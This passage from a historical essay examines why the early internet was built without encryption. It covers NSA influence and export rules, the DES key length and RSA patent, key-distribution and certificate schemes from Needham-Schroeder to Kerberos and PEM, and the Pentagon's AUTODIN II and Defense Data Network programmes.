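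Meyer based his July 1977 letter to the IEEE on these rules. He wrote that the IEEE and its authors might be open to prosecution for exporting articles on cryptography. Hellman and two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present their work at an IEEE symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, advised them that publication was lawful, according to Corrigan-Gibbs. As Hellman remembers it, Schwartz added that Stanford would defend them in court but couldn't pay their fine or go to jail for them. Schwartz also thought a professor could survive a long court case better than a student, so Hellman gave Merkle's and Pohlig's talks while they stood on the stage. The symposium passed without incident.

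The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought a law to restrict research on cryptography, but failed to get one. He settled for a voluntary scheme, starting in 1980, in which researchers sent the agency their papers before publication. The National Research Council found that the NSA had asked for only a few changes. So the government did not stop open publication, although researchers in 1977 could not have known that it wouldn't.

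The government could also order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret. It did this to George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and later lifted the order. Reason's *Data Privacy* describes another order, against a group of private inventors, which the government rescinded in October 1978 after the NSA decided that the danger was "less severe than originally perceived". Such orders could frighten a small company, but the government had no patent application for TCP/IP to act on, because Cerf and Kahn had decided not to patent it.

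Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that in the decades after the Second World War, the government classed all cryptography as a munition, whatever its purpose. A munitions export licence named both the product and the actual customer, and approval could take weeks or months, even for sales to allies. Manufacturers who sold through dealers often didn't know who the final customer was, so they couldn't fill in the form.

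### The length of the DES key

The National Bureau of Standards organised the search for a public cipher, but only the NSA had the skill to evaluate IBM's submission. IBM's design had a 64-bit key, and the NSA asked for 48 bits. According to the NSA's own history, quoted in *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014), "they compromised on a 56-bit key." (The National Research Council gives the original length as 128 bits, probably because it relies on a 1973 article about Lucifer, IBM's earlier cipher.) Inman told an audience in 1979 that the charge of tampering with DES to weaken it was "totally false", but the declassified history shows that he misled them about the key length.

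Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the eight lost bits made the search 256 times easier. The million-chip machine that Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1977 could have tried every 56-bit key in about 20 hours, but would have needed about seven months to try every 64-bit key. With the 48-bit key that the NSA wanted, it would have finished in under five minutes. If computing power for a given price doubles every 18 months, eight more bits would have given DES about 12 more years of protection against such a search.

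But some of the changes the NSA suggested improved DES by protecting it against a method of attack that few people outside the agency and IBM then knew about. By 1986 the agency had certified more than 400 products that used DES. Even slightly weakened, DES was far more useful to the designers of a public network than a stronger cipher they could not mention, because anyone could use it.

In the mid-1980s the agency announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and would promote classified hardware that was incompatible with them. Banks had invested heavily in DES and worried about the cost of switching. Congress gave responsibility for civilian standards to the National Bureau of Standards in 1987, and the bureau renewed DES the next year. A network that had adopted DES in 1978 would have faced the same uncertainty after only ten years.

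### The patent on RSA

MIT applied for a patent on RSA in December 1977, received it in September 1983, and held it until September 2000. The patent covered only the United States, because the inventors had described the method publicly before they applied. A programmer in London could therefore use RSA without paying anyone, but export law made it hard to get American software that contained it. American companies could get the software but needed a patent licence to sell it.

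In 1978 the pending patent on RSA was more a risk than an obstacle. The designers would have had to write RSA into a standard before anyone knew whether MIT would get the patent or what it would charge. They could have asked MIT for free use, as IBM granted for DES. The government had helped pay for the research and had rights to use the result, so the patent would not have kept RSA off the Defense Department's hosts. The patent mattered much more after 1983, when private companies began to write most of the networking software.

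Later patents also threatened packet encryption. By 1996 the internet provider Uunet held two whose claims might have covered some or all versions of IPsec. Engineers tried to defeat them by showing that the ideas were old, which led Kent to write down the history of devices such as Black-Crypto-Red. One contributor to *Network Encryption* recommended a 1985 study for DARPA on where to put encryption in a network, but the study was classified.

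### A network with a site in London

Foreign participation was part of the internet from the beginning. According to *Internet Answers to Questions*, a recollection by one of the designers, three places implemented the first full specification of TCP in 1975: Stanford, Bolt Beranek and Newman, and University College London. If the specification had required encryption with DES once that was available, the Americans could have published the protocol, and the British could have written their own DES program from the published standard. But the Americans would have needed a licence to send them a finished program or chips.

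The Defense Department could probably have arranged export licences for a handful of research sites in allied countries. That approach would have failed once dozens of manufacturers were selling TCP/IP to customers they never met. In a 2026 message to a mailing list on internet history, Brian Carpenter quotes Greg Skinner's opinion that the government was far more liberal about internet technology than about cryptography, and that the internet and its technology might not have spread so easily under tighter controls. This is the strongest point in the export argument, because compulsory encryption in TCP/IP would have made the whole networking program a munition.

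The designers could have reduced this problem by making encryption optional and putting the cipher in a separate module. A manufacturer could then have exported everything else, and foreign users could have added their own DES module. Officials might have objected to software designed to accept a cipher, but they would have had a weaker case.

The export rules did more damage as the market grew. Diffie and Landau write that the typical American computer company made over half its sales abroad, and that making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, especially since the two had to work together. So companies often left strong encryption out of both. In 1992 the NSA agreed to quicker export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. DES has about 65,000 times as many possible keys, and a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in a month or so.

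By then the rules were also becoming absurd. Philip Zimmermann wrote a free program for encrypting email, Pretty Good Privacy, with keys far longer than the rules allowed, and a federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government took no action against the book. In 1996 control of most cryptographic exports moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in January 2000, eight months before the RSA patent expired, new rules gave the industry most of what it wanted. The law thus did the most harm in the years when ordinary computers were getting fast enough to encrypt everything.

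### If the NSA had been neutral

If the NSA had taken no position in 1978, it would not have bargained over the DES key or expressed reservations to Cerf, and nobody on its staff would have written to the IEEE. But it still would not have released its own designs, and the State Department's rules would still have been in force.

| Item | As things stood in 1978 | With a neutral NSA |
|---|---|---|
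| A protocol with fields for keys and check values | Publishable, with some legal worry | Publishable |
| DES | Public, with a 56-bit key | Public, probably with a 64-bit key |
| DES chips and programs for foreign sites | A licence for each customer | A licence for each customer, probably easier to get |
| RSA | Public, with a patent pending | The same |
| The NSA's own devices and ways of handling keys | Secret | Secret |

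If the NSA had been neutral, surprisingly little would have changed formally. The main effect would have been to make Cerf and Kahn more willing to propose an optional standard built on DES, since they would not have expected their most expert partner to dislike it. That might have been enough to get one into the 1981 specification. The NSA's attitude therefore did real harm, though nobody can measure how much.

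It is less clear that many people would have turned the option on. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that when strong encryption became available, "there was no demand" for it outside governments. He had an interest in saying so, since his agency had helped restrict the supply. But Cerf, who had no such interest, said in the 2009 interview that the business world "just didn't care" about security in the early years. Diffie and Landau offer a partial answer to both. Encryption costs a lot to set up and is worth little until nearly everyone has it, so weak demand for separate products is a poor guide to how people would have treated a feature that came with the network.

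Even with the NSA's full support, the Internet's designers would still have lacked much of what they needed to secure it, as the agency's secure telephones show. In the 1970s the NSA learned that the Soviet Union was intercepting calls that American companies sent by microwave radio, and it warned IBM that Soviet agents were listening to its executives. The government then paid for encrypted telephones for officials and defence contractors. Landau writes that the first model, in the late 1970s, cost $35,000. The second cost about half as much, but it relied on a central system to manage the keys for every call, which made it so slow that people used it only when they had plenty of time or were sure they would discuss something classified. Although the NSA had the ciphers, the money and customers who had to obey it, it didn't produce a popular model until 1987.

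## Who would have issued the keys and vouched for identities

Someone has to get keys to both ends of every conversation on a computer network, as with the NSA's second secure telephone but on a larger scale. Each end also needs evidence that the other is the intended host. Faster processors would not have solved either problem.

### One key for every pair

*Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992) reports 213 hosts on the internet in August 1981 and 313,000 in October 1990. If every pair of hosts needed its own key, *n* hosts would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, which is 22,578 for the 1981 count and about 49 billion for the 1990 count. The 1990 count came from a program that worked through the network's name directory but could not read some sites' entries, so the true number of hosts was probably higher.

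The keys would have been easy to store but hard to deliver. Each host in 1990 would have held 312,999 DES keys of eight bytes each, about 2.5 megabytes in total. The network had grown from 159,000 hosts a year earlier, or by about 420 a day, and each new host would have needed a separate key for every host already there. Roughly 100 million new keys a day would have had to travel by routes that no eavesdropper could reach.

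Most hosts never communicate with most others, so a real network would have needed far fewer keys than one for every pair. But nobody knows in advance which pairs will need a key. If hosts can reach only those they have already made arrangements with, the network becomes a set of closed groups, like the users of the Private Line Interface.

### A centre that every host trusts

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, showed how a key distribution centre could introduce two hosts that had never exchanged a key. Each host shares one long-term key with the centre. When host A wants to talk to host B, the protocol has five messages:

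1. A sends the centre its own name, B's name and a number that it has never used before. None of this is encrypted.
2. The centre invents a key for the conversation. It replies with A's number, B's name, the new key and a sealed note for B, all encrypted with A's long-term key. The note contains the new key and A's name, encrypted with B's long-term key.
3. A forwards the note to B, the only host that can open it.
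4. B picks a number of its own, encrypts it with the new key and sends it to A.
5. A subtracts one from B's number and returns the result, encrypted with the same key.

The second message includes B's name because an intruder could otherwise change the name in the first message to X, and A would talk to X while believing it was talking to B. It also includes A's number to stop the intruder from replaying an old reply and making A reuse an old key. The last two messages are meant to show B that it is not receiving a replay of old messages.

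The Needham–Schroeder shared-key protocol fails if an old conversation key leaks, as Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco pointed out in 1981. Suppose an attacker recorded the third message of a past conversation between A and B and later obtained the key inside it. The attacker can send that message to B again. B can't tell that it is old, so B replies with a fresh challenge encrypted with the old key, which the attacker can decrypt and answer. The protocol's inventors accepted in *Authentication Revisited* that an enemy could go on impersonating A this way indefinitely.

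Denning and Sacco proposed putting the time inside the note so that B could reject an old one. This requires every host to have a reasonably accurate clock, which Needham and Schroeder had tried to avoid. They later proposed that B supply a number before A contacts the centre, and that the centre copy this number into the note.

The public-key version of the protocol had a different flaw, which Gavin Lowe published in 1995. According to a catalogue at LSV, a French research laboratory, if A opens a conversation with a dishonest host, that host can pass A's messages on to B, use A to decrypt B's reply, and convince B that it is A. Adding the responder's name to one message fixed the flaw. Needham and Schroeder had warned that such protocols were prone to "extremely subtle errors", and it took 17 years for anyone to publish this one. A protocol fixed in the internet's standards in 1978 would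 probably have contained a similar mistake, so it would have needed a way to change its messages as well as its ciphers.

### Kerberos at MIT

MIT built the best-known working system based on these ideas. *Kerberos* (Steiner, Neuman and Schiller, 1988) describes a campus where students could restart any workstation with their own software, so a server could not rely on the workstation to identify its user.

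A user types a name, and the Kerberos server sends back a reply encrypted with a key derived from that user's password. The workstation asks for the password, decrypts the reply, and obtains a ticket good for eight hours. The workstation uses this ticket to request others, one for each mail or file server, so the user types the password only once and it never crosses the network. With each ticket, the workstation sends its current time, encrypted with the key that came with the ticket. The server rejects the request if that time differs from its own clock by more than a few minutes.

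From January 1987, Kerberos was the only way to log in to the project's system, which had 5,000 users and 65 servers. A separate key for each pair of user and server would have meant 325,000 keys, but Kerberos needed only about 5,065, one for each user and one for each server. This is good evidence that ordinary users could cope with a key system if all they saw of it was a password. Cerf's fear of locking out undisciplined students therefore looks exaggerated, at least for a system with professional staff to reset passwords.

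Kerberos had weaknesses even at MIT. Kohl, Neuman and Ts'o explain in *The Evolution of the Kerberos Authentication Service* that an eavesdropper could record the first reply and try one password after another on it without anyone noticing. The remote-login programs also fell back on their old method, which trusted source addresses, whenever Kerberos authentication failed. This kept them compatible with other machines but left any machine that still accepted the old method open to Morris's attack.

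### Between organisations

A key centre works inside a university because one institution already has authority over everyone involved. MIT's registration program checked each new user's name and identification number against the institute's records. The administrators kept the central machine in a locked room. They could already have read most of the mail on their servers, so trusting them with the keys added little risk.

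None of this holds between strangers, because a centre of this kind generates the conversation keys, and whoever runs it can decrypt any conversation they have recorded. If the US Defense Department had run one centre for the whole internet, a British or French laboratory would have had to accept that a foreign government could read its traffic.

Kerberos therefore divided the world into realms, each with its own centre. Two realms could cooperate if their administrators agreed on a shared key, but each pair of realms again needed its own key. Most sites named their realms after their internet domains, and Lottor counted 9,300 domains in October 1990. If each domain had been a realm, linking every pair would have taken about 43 million keys.

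Version 5 of Kerberos, whose design began in 1989, arranged the realms in a tree. Each realm exchanged keys only with its parent and its children, so 9,300 realms would have needed about 9,300 links, far fewer than if every pair had exchanged keys. A request would go up the tree and down the other side, collecting a ticket at each step. Steiner and colleagues had already identified the weakness of this approach, which is that the last server has to rely on every realm along the path to identify the user, and a single dishonest one can deceive it. A Version 5 ticket lists the realms it passed through, so a server can reject it based on its path, but someone would still have had to run the realm at the top.

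Needham and Schroeder had faced the same problem in 1978. They thought it "inexpedient" for a large network to have one central naming authority, so they gave each naming authority its own key servers. But they suggested that these servers might find one another through a master server that held all their secret keys, so all of them would have had to trust that one server.

Export law was another obstacle. In *Kerberos documentation* (April 1988), Steiner announced that MIT would release Kerberos to the public, except for the encryption library, which "probably can't be exported".

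### Certificates

Public-key cryptography stops the centre from reading everyone's messages, because users never give it their private keys. Diffie and Hellman imagined a public file, like a telephone directory, that would return anyone's public key. Every host would have to consult it before contacting a stranger, so it would become a bottleneck and an obvious target.

In his bachelor's thesis at MIT in May 1978, Loren Kohnfelder proposed the certificate as a way around this. The authority signs it once and gives it to the key's owner, who can show it to anyone. The recipient checks the signature without contacting the authority. Needham and Schroeder came close to the same idea that year when they noted that their server could hold signed entries that were prepared elsewhere and did not need to be secret.

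Withdrawing a certificate is the hard part. If a thief copies a private key, the matching certificate still looks valid. The authority has to publish a list of cancelled certificates, and users have to fetch it regularly, which brings back some of the reliance on a central service.

The ARPANET of 1981 was small and had a single sponsor, so someone could have vouched for its hosts. The obvious candidate was the Network Information Center at SRI, which registered practically every host and maintained the official table of names and addresses. A 512-bit public key is 64 bytes long, so adding one for each of 213 hosts would have lengthened the table by less than 14 kilobytes. SRI could have signed the table, and each site would have needed only the key for checking SRI's signature delivered by hand. Black-Crypto-Red, which used shared keys, already had an automatic key centre at about that time.

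This chance ended when the domain name system, introduced around 1984, replaced the single table with thousands of separately managed ones. The new system could have carried signed keys down its hierarchy. Engineers did eventually add signatures, but the top of the hierarchy had none until 2010.

In 1988 the CCITT, a body in which the world's telephone administrations set standards, published X.509, the first international standard for certificates, as part of its plan for a worldwide electronic directory. Every person, organisation and machine would have a unique name built from a country, an organisation and so on down. A certificate linked such a name to a public key, and a chain of certificates led up to an authority that the person or machine checking it already trusted. The format is still in use, but the worldwide directory that was supposed to supply the names never came into being.

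### The single tree planned for email

The internet's own engineers tried to build an identity system on X.509 for a standard called Privacy-Enhanced Mail. They published the first specifications in 1987 and the final set in 1993. Stephen Kent, who had designed the MIT terminal protocols in 1976, wrote the part on certificates.

The plan called for a single hierarchy, headed by a registration authority operating under the Internet Society, a non-profit body founded in 1992. This authority would certify a second level of authorities, each with a published policy on how carefully it checked identities. The second level would certify organisations such as companies and universities, which would certify their own members. An organisation could issue certificates only for names that fell under its own, so a university could not vouch for a bank's employee. Anyone could check any signature starting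 from the top authority's public key.

The plan had real merits. Anyone could see who was entitled to vouch for whom, and a careless university could do no harm outside its own branch. But hardly anybody used it, for several reasons:

- The tree had to grow from the top. A user could not get a certificate until the employer had become an authority, which required an authority above it and a functioning root. Each had to accept costs and possible legal liability before there was anyone to write to.
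- Certificates used the names of the worldwide directory, which most people didn't have. They had email addresses.
- Every message had to carry a signature. A user who wanted only to hide the contents still needed an identity.
- The system depended on RSA, with its American patent and the export rules.

Zimmermann's Pretty Good Privacy competed with Privacy-Enhanced Mail from 1991. It let any user sign any other user's key, so two friends could start using it immediately, without anyone's permission. This worked well for small groups but less well for strangers, who might have no acquaintance in common. In the early 1990s, Kohl and colleagues still hoped to connect Kerberos to the "evolving certificate infrastructure" for Privacy-Enhanced Mail. In 1995, its engineers published a successor that separated signing from encryption and no longer required directory names.

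The system that spread on the web abandoned the single root. From the mid-1990s, browser makers shipped their programs with a built-in list of authorities, most of them companies, that certified websites. Ordinary visitors needed no certificate. This removed most of the registration work, because a shop has to prove its name to a customer before taking a card number, but the customer can stay anonymous until paying.

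The web's solution also broke Needham and Schroeder's rule that a badly run server should have "no effect for good or ill" on other servers' clients, because any authority on a browser's list could vouch for any site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. The web's solution was looser than the engineers of 1993 had wanted, but a stricter one probably would not have spread as far.

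### Encryption without identity

All these systems rest on the assumption that encryption is useful only if the two hosts know each other's identities. The strongest argument against the designers is that encryption can be useful without that knowledge. Diffie and Hellman's method lets two hosts agree on a secret key without a centre to issue keys, a certificate or any earlier contact.

For example, suppose everyone knows the prime number 23 and the base 5. A picks a secret number, 4, and sends B the remainder when 5⁴ is divided by 23, which is 4. B picks 3 and sends A the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. A then raises B's number to A's own secret power, and 10⁴ divided by 23 leaves a remainder of 18. B does the same with A's number, and 4³ divided by 23 also leaves 18. Both now have the key 18, which never crossed the network. With a prime of hundreds of digits, an eavesdropper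 who has both transmitted numbers has no practical way to find the key.

The method fails if the attacker can intercept and replace messages. Suppose an intermediary picks 2 as its secret, divides 5² by 23, and sends the remainder, 2, to each side in place of the real number. A computes 2⁴ and gets 16. B computes 2³ and gets 8. The intermediary can calculate both keys, so it decrypts everything from A, reads or alters it, and encrypts it again for B. Neither side notices, because neither can tell who sent the number it received.

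Kent had drawn this distinction in his 1976 thesis. A passive wiretapper only listens, while an active one can alter, delay or invent messages. He modelled the intruder as a large hostile computer through which every message had to pass. Needham and Schroeder made the same assumption, and wrote that it might seem extreme but was "the only safe one". By that standard, an exchange without identities is broken. The standard was right for a bank or an army, but it did not count the benefit of stopping most eavesdroppers on a network that had no encryption at all.

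Andrea Bittau and colleagues, at Stanford and University College London, worked out such a method in detail in 2010. Their extension to TCP, called tcpcrypt, encrypts a connection whenever both hosts support it:

1. While opening the connection, each host signals in an optional header field that it can encrypt. A host that doesn't understand the field ignores it, and the connection continues unencrypted.
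2. The client sends a temporary public key.
3. The server encrypts a random secret with that key and returns it. Both sides derive the conversation keys from the secret.
4. Both sides also compute an identifier for the session. An intermediary that made a separate agreement with each side would leave them with different identifiers.

The 2010 version used RSA keys instead of Diffie and Hellman's exchange, but its protection had the same limits. The client did the slower part of the calculation, and in the developers' tests a server could accept connections 36 times as fast as with the protocol that secured websites.

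The fourth step lets programs that have a password, a certificate or some other proof of identity use it to check whether the two identifiers match, since a mismatch exposes an intermediary. Encryption can therefore come first, with individual programs adding authentication later. In the small example, A and B would only have to compare 16 with 8 to detect the intermediary.

It is even easier for an active attacker to delete the signal in the first step, so that both hosts carry on without encryption. But the attacker must control a point on the path and act as the connection opens. A listener who only records traffic can't read it. Reading millions of connections would mean interfering with each one, and some users would eventually check for interference. If the server refused unencrypted connections, the exchange would even have stopped Morris's attack, because an attacker who never sees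 the server's replies can't complete the exchange.

Hosts can also remember each other's keys. SSH, a replacement for earlier remote login programs that Tatu Ylönen released in 1995, stores a server's public key on the first visit and warns the user if it later changes. To avoid detection, an attacker impersonating the server has to intercept the first connection and every one after it. SSH spread quickly without a global authority, which is strong evidence that the identity problem was smaller than the designers of Privacy-Enhanced Mail thought.

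### Whether it was possible in 1978 or 1990

In 1978 the method had been public for two years, and the sponsor still had the authority to require it. By the step count given earlier, an exchange with a 512-bit prime would have taken a VAX about five seconds. Two hosts could have kept the resulting key for a day, so a VAX that talked to 50 others would have used a little over four minutes of processor time a day agreeing on keys. Encrypting the traffic itself was harder because hosts lacked DES chips and fast encryption software.

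The knowledge, equipment and authority existed in 1978 to add an optional exchange to the TCP standard, but not to make encryption the default. Adding the exchange would also have required someone to argue for protection that experts regarded as incomplete. The first flaw in Needham and Schroeder's protocol became known only after three years, so a new method also carried a risk of hidden mistakes.

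By 1990 an ordinary workstation could encrypt a remote-login session in software, though users might have noticed a delay. A reader of the Linux news site LWN, smoogen (2010), recalled in *Transport-level encryption with Tcpcrypt* that in the late 1980s most people turned off the encryption in their Kerberos systems because it used so much processor time. This is a single anonymous recollection, but it fits the delays of up to two-thirds of a second per keystroke calculated earlier for slow DES software.

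Nobody could have forced 313,000 hosts to adopt the exchange, but a few large manufacturers could have introduced it on their own. TCP already had room for optional fields, and the 1989 standard for hosts required them to ignore any they didn't recognise. The obstacles by then were mostly legal, and did not include missing identities. The main ones were the export rules and an American patent on Diffie and Hellman's method that ran from 1980 to 1997.

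Even in 2010, with none of those problems, tcpcrypt did not come into general use. It became an experimental internet standard in 2019, when most web traffic already had another kind of encryption. Its failure is weak evidence of how the same idea would have fared as part of TCP from the start, when it would have had no installed rival, but it does show that optional protection may stay unused.

### The price of a global identity system

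The alternative was a system that gave every user a verified name. In 1981 SRI could have run it for the Defense Department, but only for the department's own network and guests. By 1988 the most likely international operators were the telephone administrations behind X.509, many of which were state monopolies. An authority that issues names can also refuse or cancel them. Diffie's warning about a command and control system concerns this power.

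How much anonymity people would have lost depends on what the certificates named. Certificates for hosts would have revealed little, since every packet already had a source address. Certificates for individual people would have revealed much more. The directory's plan identified private individuals by where they lived, and a signature on every message would have given the recipient proof of authorship to show to an employer or a court. Needham and Schroeder listed that proof as a benefit for someone who needs to show that a superior gave an order, but an employee reporting a superior's misconduct would be much less likely to welcome it.

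The planners of Privacy-Enhanced Mail saw the danger and allowed for "persona" certificates, which would vouch for a key without revealing its owner's name. But anyone who knows the name behind a pseudonym can reveal it or be forced to. In the 1990s, hundreds of thousands of people used a service in Finland, run by Johan Helsingius, that removed senders' names from messages. In 1995 the police made him disclose one user's identity. Even if nobody has a record of the owner's name, a long-lived key links everything the owner does with it, so one careless message can reveal who sent the rest. A temporary key, made for one connection and then discarded, doesn't link that connection to any others.

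## Whether a secured network would have lost to its rivals

Even a network with a good system for keys and identities would have needed people to join it. Cerf's remark about traction was a guess, but the US Defense Department came close to testing it. From 1976 the department developed AUTODIN II, a packet network with strong security requirements. On 2 April 1982 it cancelled the project in favour of a network built from ARPANET technology. The winning design had a security plan too, so this was not simply a case of a secure network losing to an insecure one.

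### Security inside the switches

AUTODIN II was supposed to carry unclassified messages, intelligence reports and nuclear war plans over the same lines. The Defense Department leased it from Western Union, the telegraph company. Crocker (2025), in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 69, Issue 11*, relates a story someone told him that Western Union beat Bolt Beranek and Newman to the contract because officials thought the ARPANET wasn't secure enough.

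The Defense Science Board (1982), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed AUTODIN II in the project's last months. By its account, the network depended on a "security kernel", software in each switch that kept traffic of different classifications apart. Testers had to establish that the kernel could be trusted, and nobody could reach it from outside. The designers left out end-to-end encryption, so messages were readable inside every switch, and each switch therefore needed a large, guarded building with staff. The network had only four of its eight planned switches when it partly opened in July 1981.

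AUTODIN II competed with the ARPANET's switches more than with TCP. While retyping a TCP/IP program written for Unix in 1978 and 1979, Paul Ruizendaal found that a significant part of its code dealt with security, priorities and user groups, apparently to suit AUTODIN II. He mentioned this in a query, which Day (2017) answered in *Autodin II*. So at least one early version of TCP/IP already provided for a network with much stricter rules than the ARPANET's.

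### The contest between the two designs

In September 1981 the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the Defense Department's long-distance networks, had two design teams compete. One extended AUTODIN II with Western Union's help. The other worked with Bolt Beranek and Newman on an enlarged ARPANET called Replica. Both had to meet the same requirements, and neither could discuss its work with the other. A third team criticised the proposals, scored the revised versions, and chose Replica on 25 February 1982.

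The requirements were poor. *Modeling Efforts for the AUTODIN II "Fly-Off" Study* (Prishivalko, 1983) describes the file of users' needs that both teams started from. It listed one system with numerous terminals but no computer, gave "HQ 5th Battalion" as a location, and often specified lines too slow for their traffic. Engineers corrected what they could and used a formula to invent traffic figures for nearly every system. The result was a list of 488 host computers and 1,446 terminals and concentrators. Both teams had the same errors, so the comparison suffered little, but the errors matter for the later cost overrun.

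The Defense Science Board then evaluated the designs itself, judging them on technology, survivability, security, cost, user satisfaction, and the chance of eventually getting everyone onto one network.

It strongly preferred Replica on technology. The ARPANET's software had been through years of heavy use and repair. Replica also had newer switches and better routing, and the government would own the system instead of leasing it, which would make changes easier.

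The designs differed less in survivability. A well-aimed nuclear attack on 20 switches would have cut Replica's connectivity to about a tenth, and destroying only eight would have had a similar effect on AUTODIN II. The Soviet Union had more than enough weapons for either attack. But Replica's switches needed no permanent staff, so the military could later move or disguise them.

The cost estimates heavily favoured Replica, but the Board didn't trust them because they were based on figures from contractors who had not committed to those prices. The Board gave no totals, but it expected Replica to be cheaper in the long run and more expensive at first, since the department would have to pay to end Western Union's lease and quickly find another service for the users who had been about to join.

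One member, John Stenbit, accepted the choice but noted that the evaluation concentrated on points in its favour. The executive secretary of the Board's task force was Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official. According to Crocker's second-hand account, Walker had expected AUTODIN II to run into trouble and had commissioned a study showing that ARPANET technology could be made secure. That is a reason for some caution about the Board's verdict, but evaluators at the Defense Communications Agency, which had managed AUTODIN II for years, had already reached the same verdict.

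### How far security caused the failure

AUTODIN II had several problems at once, and security contributed to most of them.

| Problem | Contribution of security | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| A two-year programme took four and a half | Disputes over the format and documentation of the kernel caused much of the delay | Western Union's management |
| Few switches, so poor survivability | Readable messages required guarded, staffed sites | Survivability wasn't a major requirement in 1976 |
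| Rising cost | Rework on the kernel, and long lines to a few distant switches | Higher telephone tariffs |
| Difficulty of making changes | Engineers couldn't take measurements inside the kernel, and every software change needed a new certificate | Western Union owned the system |
| Weaker routing and older computers | None reported | Design choices |
| Reluctant users | Delay, and charges for features they didn't need | A preference for lines under their own control |

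So security was probably the largest cause of the delay. But the Board says it came to prefer Replica "without regard to" the troubles of the AUTODIN II programme. Both can be true, because the delays led the Pentagon to look for an alternative, which then won mainly on its design. The Board also concluded that engineers could have made either network secure.

The trouble came from AUTODIN II's particular method of providing security, which required proof that every instruction in a program had only its intended effect. AUTODIN II's switches ran about 150,000 lines of source code, while the ARPANET's ran 15,000 lines of object code (a different unit, so the true ratio is uncertain). Replica's planners intended to encrypt messages before they reached the switches, which the Board said "tends to decouple security from almost all other issues". The most sensitive users would probably have required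 encryption on AUTODIN II as well, despite its kernel.

Day, an engineer who says he predicted the failure on the day the contract was awarded, remembers cost overruns and overly complex specifications. He and his colleagues told the contracting officer that a separate network for each level of secrecy would be cheaper. He was recalling events from 35 years earlier, but his account matches the Board's view that the expensive requirement was handling different levels of secrecy safely on shared switches.

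The Board also complained that the NSA had to certify the system but wasn't responsible for making it work. The agency was being asked to prove that no threat existed, and officials had difficulty overruling it. "It's hard to vote against security," the Board wrote. In October 1982 the Board warned that rewriting the ARPANET's well-tested switch code to NSA standards could make the network so unstable that the hidden flaw the NSA feared would be a minor concern by comparison. None of the NSA's stated objections to the preferred plan involved an actual loss of classified information.

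### What the replacement protected

The new system was called the Defense Data Network. The Defense Communications Agency's *Defense Data Network Subscriber Security Guide* (1983) describes a classified and an unclassified half, joined by "gates". Encrypted classified traffic could pass through a gate and cross the unclassified half, but traffic from unclassified users could never enter the classified half.

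Every classified host would connect through an Internet Private Line Interface, the manually keyed device described earlier. The guide estimates that the network would need 970 of these devices at 475 sites, assuming the largest probable number of subscribers. Of these, 500 were for hosts that handled Secret material and 30 were for the gates. The estimate includes none for unclassified hosts, for which the network would neither provide nor require end-to-end encryption.

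Unclassified users were to get lighter protection. DES would encrypt the lines between switches in the continental United States, and a military cipher would protect the lines overseas. The switches would sit in locked or guarded rooms. People who dialled in would need an account number and a password, a requirement the original Replica plan had left out. MILNET, the unclassified network, introduced this login in February 1984, ten years after Metcalfe complained about anonymous dial-in users.

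The Defense Department therefore decided, in planning MILNET, that most of its own computers could do without end-to-end encryption. This supports the designers of TCP/IP, since the department had money, expert advice and a real enemy, and made much the same choice. It also suggests that the department thought a login and link encryption were worth having even for ordinary traffic.

By the time of the Defense Science Board's second report (1985), development of the heavier devices was more than a year late, and their expected price had risen from $25,000 each to between $45,000 and $60,000. Buyers had a reason to wait for Blacker, the planned successor, which was supposed to cost only $6,000 to $8,000. But Blacker's own schedule had been slipping almost daily. Factories had taken four or five years to make enough of the cipher machines that went inside the heavier devices.

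The department had meant to merge the two halves in 1986 but repeatedly put this off. The Board listed several reasons for the delay and called unresolved security concerns the most important. Meanwhile, the defence networks served 204 hosts and had requests to connect 4,573.

Users found their own ways around the separation. In the message Crocker was answering, Jack Haverty, who worked on the network at Bolt Beranek and Newman, recalls that the US Army in Europe bought supplies through a "mail gateway". This was a soldier who sat at a desk with two terminals, one on the secure system and one on a public network, and retyped messages from one to the other.

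### The audit of 1990

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Defense Data Network* (1990) reports that the projected cost for fiscal years 1982 to 1992 had risen from $421 million to $1.039 billion. The unclassified half was at least three years late. By June 1989 it had 1,346 hosts and a backlog of another 5,964.

These figures are weak support for the argument that security is ruinous, because by the same date the agency had encrypted less than 5% of MILNET within the continental United States. The auditors attributed more than 70% of the programme's cost, or over $727 million, to the unclassified network. So a network with very little encryption was late and by itself cost more than the original estimate for both halves.

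Growth is a better explanation for much of the increase. The original plan provided for 488 hosts and 1,446 terminals, the same totals that the engineers had compiled from the faulty requirements file. Hosts on the unclassified half alone rose to 2.8 times the plan, while the projected cost of the whole network rose to 2.5 times the estimate. The agency defended itself with a similar comparison, which the auditors called oversimplified because each additional user shares the fixed costs. The auditors also found plenty of bad management. The army, for example, was still paying for private lines that the network had already replaced.

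Nobody had isolated the causes of the increase, so security's share can only be estimated. If the agency had bought all 970 private line devices, the rise in their price would have added between $19 million and $34 million, or 3% to 6% of the $618 million increase. This estimate leaves out other encryption equipment, guarded sites and staff. The auditors also say that "military features" accounted for about 35% of the network's total cost. That figure is hard to interpret because the features included standard protocols and message priorities as well as encryption between switches, and because the auditors found that the agency wasn't implementing them. Security probably explains most of the delay in merging the two halves, but only a small part of the extra cost.

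The history of the encryption planned for MILNET is more revealing than the total. In late 1984 the agency began planning to replace DES on the unclassified lines with military-grade equipment. A new plan in 1987 called for all of MILNET to have it by 1988. The agency had already ordered 3,828 cipher machines for the network, but it never drew up detailed installation plans, and many sites had no money for the work. From 1986 an average of about 2,100 machines sat in storage at an air force base in Texas. In 1988 the NSA decided that some of the lines didn't need encryption. The agency had dropped a modest plan for a stronger one and carried out very little of either. Nobody can say whether it would have completed the DES plan on time, but that plan was less demanding.

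### The civilian rivals

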